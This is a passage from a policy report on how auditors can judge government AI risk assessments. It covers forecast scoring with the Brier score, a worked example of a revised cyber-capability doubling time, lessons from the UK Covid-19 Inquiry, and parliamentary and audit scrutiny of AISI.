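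People who want more oversight object that the rules are secret and that companies don't have to follow them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants frontier AI to be overseen by a civilian agency whose decisions people can question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

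Those who want less oversight doubt that the scheme is really voluntary. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policies. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but a company that has watched the government take a rival's models off the market may not feel free to refuse a review. Smaller and open-source developers also worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, and the accord says its steps might later become law.

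The two sides' complaints can both be true, because a company willing to defy the government can ignore the framework, while a cautious one may obey rules that nobody has written down. Publishing the framework would help the cautious company and its smaller rivals with little harm to security. To deal with a developer that refuses to submit a dangerous model, officials would still need either a legal duty to submit or a clear statement of when they will use export controls.

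## Checking whether the work is done well

An auditor can judge strategic awareness by asking whether an assessment was accurate, came early enough, reached someone who could act, and changed a decision. An accurate forecast does little good if it arrives only a week before an attack, or if it arrives early but stays in a junior official's inbox.

| Question | Test | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
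| Was it accurate? | Score dated forecasts against what happened | Nothing definite enough to score, or errors that mostly run in one direction |
| Was it early enough? | Count the months from the briefing to the arrival of the capability, then subtract the defence's lead time | A negative number, or briefings that mostly repeat the news |
| Did it reach someone who could act? | Ask the responsible officials what they heard and when | They heard it from the press, or remember a different finding |
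| Did it change a decision? | Compare plans and budgets from before and after the briefing | Officials say the work "informed policy" but can't name a decision |

A minister who reads an assessment and leaves a plan alone has still used it, provided that somebody recorded the reason.

### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

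(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose a team gave a 20% chance that an open-weight model would complete a certain simulated attack by June, and one did. The team scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A team that gave a 70% chance scores 0.09. If no model had completed the attack, the two teams would have scored 0.04 and 0.49.

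The score on a single forecast is weak evidence, because an event correctly given a 20% chance will still happen one time in five. An auditor therefore averages the scores from dozens of questions. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time, so a team whose average is worse than that has added nothing. Forecasts that simply extend the latest trend are harder to beat, but a team of paid analysts should beat them.

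The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but reports f can expect a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p. Exaggerating a danger to get a minister's attention or understating it therefore makes the expected score worse.

However, the score works badly for rare disasters. Suppose two teams each answer 20 questions about severe attacks, and one of the attacks happens. A team that gave every attack a 1% chance averages 0.049, while a team that gave every attack a 10% chance averages 0.050. The scores are almost the same, but only the second team's forecasts would have supported a protective measure worth taking at any chance above 5%. An auditor should therefore also check which decisions each forecast would have supported.

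A forecast that runs to 2030 is little use to an auditor in 2027. Teams should also make forecasts that can be checked within three to six months, and keep them in a dated register. Without a register, an auditor may find only statements too vague to score, such as the main warning in AISI's November letter.

### A plan made in December 2025

A department that read the Trends Report when it came out might have based a cyber defence plan on its eight-month doubling time. The following September, Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. The table compares growth at the two rates.

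| Months after December 2025 | Growth in the plan | Growth at the five-month rate | Actual level divided by planned level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (AISI revises its estimate internally) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 |
| 5 (AISI publishes the revision) | 1.5 times | 2 times | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2.8 times | 5.3 times | 1.9 |
| 24 | 8 times | 28 times | 3.5 |

After a year, models could complete tasks nearly twice as long as the department had planned for. The plan did not expect that level until July 2027, so a defence timed to the plan would be seven months late. The real shortfall was probably larger, because the newest models were already above the five-month trend by May.

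The forecasters deserve only part of the blame. AISI had described eight months as an upper bound, so a careful department would have tested its plan against a faster rate. AISI corrected the figure quickly, in February, but did not publish the correction until May. An auditor should find out when the department received the new figure and how long it took to change its plan.

Annual reviews are too slow for this kind of plan. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026).

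An auditor can also check whether an estimate keeps its meaning as officials repeat it. The April letter to business leaders applied AISI's cyber estimate to model capabilities in general, so a health official could have concluded that AI's biological skills were doubling as fast as its cyber skills.

### Why good warnings fail

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the leaders who use intelligence cause its worst failures more often than the people who gather or analyse it. Evidence is usually ambiguous, leaders are short of time, and they tend to fit new facts to what they already believe. Betts doubted that reorganisation could fix this, because each remedy creates its own problems. For example, if an agency appoints someone to argue against every conclusion, leaders soon ignore that person. Betts concluded that some failures are inevitable,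 so an auditor needs more than one serious failure to show that a team works badly.

*Warning about War* (2019) treats a warning of violent conflict as an attempt to persuade, whose success depends on who gives it, what it contains, and whether the recipient is ready to listen. Meyer, De Franco and Otto also caution that hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. An auditor should therefore read everything the minister received in the same week as a warning, including other warnings that came to nothing.

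The advice that followed AISI's Zero Energy test would make a good case to audit. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The advice is urgent and comes from a credible source, but because it addresses all organisations, it makes no particular person responsible for acting. Three months later, an auditor could pick 100 hospitals and councils at random and ask who read the advice, who decided what to do, and what they changed.

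### Tracing a decision

It is hard to show that an assessment changed a decision, even when a minister partly credits it, as Burnham did with AISI's advice in the transcript Byrne published.

The September statement has the same problem. After giving the five-month rate, Narayan listed £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents with AI agents, £210 million for the cyber security of public services, and £90 million over three years for resilience in the wider economy. He did not say whether the rate had affected any of these sums. Some may have been in place before AISI revised its estimate.

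Departments could make this easier by asking officials, just before an important briefing, to write down what they intend to do. If the plan changes afterwards, the auditor has a record of it from before and after the briefing. Officials will not do this for every rapid note, but they could for the few decisions each year that involve large sums or new laws.

### Warnings that look mistaken afterwards

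A warning can prevent the harm it predicts and then look like a mistake. In the 1990s, governments and companies spent heavily to repair software that stored years as two digits and might have failed in 2000. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. A successful warning can also worsen a team's Brier score, which measures forecast error. If a team gives an attack a 70% chance and the government blocks it, the team scores 0.49, where 0 is a perfect score.

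The solution is to make two forecasts, one for if the government acts and one for if it doesn't. The auditor scores only the forecast whose condition came true. To judge the other, the auditor needs a comparison. If hospitals install monitoring in stages, for instance, the auditor can compare break-ins at hospitals that have it with break-ins at hospitals still waiting for it. The comparison is fairest if officials choose the order at random, since the best-run hospitals might otherwise go first. Without such evidence, a team could claim to have prevented every disaster it predicted that didn't happen.

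Officials stop listening after repeated false alarms, which are hard to avoid when real dangers are rare. Suppose 2% of new models need an emergency response, and a test flags 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 500 models, it flags nine of the ten dangerous models and 49 harmless ones, so more than five in six alarms are false. A stricter test might flag only 2% of the harmless models but 60% of the dangerous ones. It would reduce the false alarms from 49 to about ten, but miss four dangerous models instead of one.

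Betts described this trade-off for military warning. A government can accept the more sensitive test if the first response to an alarm takes little effort, such as a second test within a week. The team should tell ministers in advance how many false alarms to expect. An auditor who finds no false alarms should ask whether the team warns only when it is already certain.

### Lessons from the Covid-19 Inquiry

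The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry is the closest official study of how a British government failed to prepare for a danger it knew about. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, focused on influenza and was virtually abandoned when Covid-19 arrived. The report, as quoted by Civil Service World, said that Britain had prepared for the "wrong" pandemic and that its emergency planning had "failed" its citizens.

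Experts and ministers were both to blame for not challenging advice enough. Ministers often lacked training in emergencies, heard too narrow a range of scientific advice and failed to question it, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS organisations. Advisers did not feel free to disagree, and groupthink weakened their advice. The policy documents were out of date and full of jargon.

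Governments also failed to carry out their plans. Hallett found that they had not learned enough from earlier exercises and outbreaks. The failure to carry out plans seems to have continued after the pandemic. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that the Inquiry found no evidence of progress on new plans from December 2023.

The danger of relying on one scenario applies to AI too. AISI's best trend data are on cyber skills, and the American classified benchmark covers only those skills, so both governments could prepare well for hacking and be surprised by another danger. Groupthink is also a risk, because people who forecast AI often rely on the same few studies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* recommends bringing in experts from outside government to challenge accepted views. For AI, these experts should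 include people who doubt that progress will continue and people who run hospitals and power networks.

Hallett also wanted a single ministerial committee at Cabinet level to oversee preparations for emergencies that affect the whole country. Burnham's AI Cabinet Committee has a similar role for AI. The Inquiry's most important recommendation, an independent statutory body for preparedness, would be harder to copy for AI. Such a body could criticise ministers more freely than AISI can from inside the Cabinet Office, but it would still need access to company data and secret intelligence.

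Other lessons need changing for AI. The Inquiry called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every five months, it would grow about 150-fold between exercises, so AI exercises need to be at least yearly. Probabilities for the worst AI scenarios are also much less reliable than those for pandemics, because planners can study centuries of outbreaks but have no comparable record for advanced AI.

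A government can ask an AI developer to delay a release or repair a safeguard, which it can't do with a virus, so preventing harm at the source deserves more attention than it gets in a pandemic plan. A laboratory can identify a virus in a patient, but investigators may never establish whether a hacker used AI, so an auditor may struggle to decide whether a predicted AI attack happened.

### Who can check the institutes

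Parliaments have done most of the public scrutiny so far. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused access to their models before release, according to WiredGov.

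The same year, a House of Lords committee called the government's "apocalyptic concerns" about AI exaggerated and urged more attention to near-term risks such as cyberattacks, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. The peers were right about cyberattacks, but their claim that the government's concerns were exaggerated looks weaker since AISI's letter to the Prime Minister. People who scrutinise forecasts should also review their own past predictions.

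In October 2026 the Commons business committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from four AI companies, and finally from AISI and government officials. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) describes how MPs put the former employees' evidence to the companies straight away, which is a good way to test claims when the documents are secret.

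The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" in its November report and identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including in independent checks on companies' safety claims and in protection for whistleblowers. Most of the gaps concern law and powers, and none concerns whether AISI's past assessments were accurate or whether departments used them.

MPs have sometimes struggled to get answers. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director that the institute had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away. In February another MP asked how adequate the government thought its risk modelling for frontier AI was. Narayan replied in writing two weeks later with a description of AISI's role. A narrower question would be harder to avoid, such as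 which doubling time a department used in its latest cyber plan and when it last changed the figure.

National audit offices are better placed to trace a decision through government files. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) has a legal right to see government documents, though it may not question the merits of a policy's objectives. It could still investigate all four of the auditor's questions. But *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) concentrates on the use of AI in public services, and the office does not appear to have published an audit of AISI. The NAO says its next study of pandemic preparedness is due in spring 2027, nearly three years after Hallett's report. An AI audit on that timetable would mostly describe models no longer in use.

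The situation is similar in the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how agencies buy AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that they collect and apply lessons from past purchases. But the GAO does not appear to have published a study of CAISI.

Outside scientists are the best judges of accuracy. They can repeat tests on public models and look for mistakes in the analysis, as they have done with METR's time horizons. AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outside scientists cannot repeat its most sensitive tests, but testers with the right clearances at an allied institute could. AISI investigated its own 2026 incident with AI agents and published the results, but an outside investigation would have been more convincing.

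Secrecy limits all of these auditors, though less than it first appears. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can read secret material, but its remit centres on the intelligence agencies. The government could let the NAO or a small panel of cleared scientists inspect AISI's private forecasts and publish accuracy scores without revealing the forecasts. The team would give the auditor each new forecast immediately, so that nobody could rewrite it later.

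Governments could also publish many assessments after a year or two. An estimate of what the best model could do in 2025 is of little use to an attacker in 2027, when better models are free to download. Test questions, weapons details and intelligence sources need protection for longer, but an auditor can publish a forecast, its date and its score without revealing any of them.
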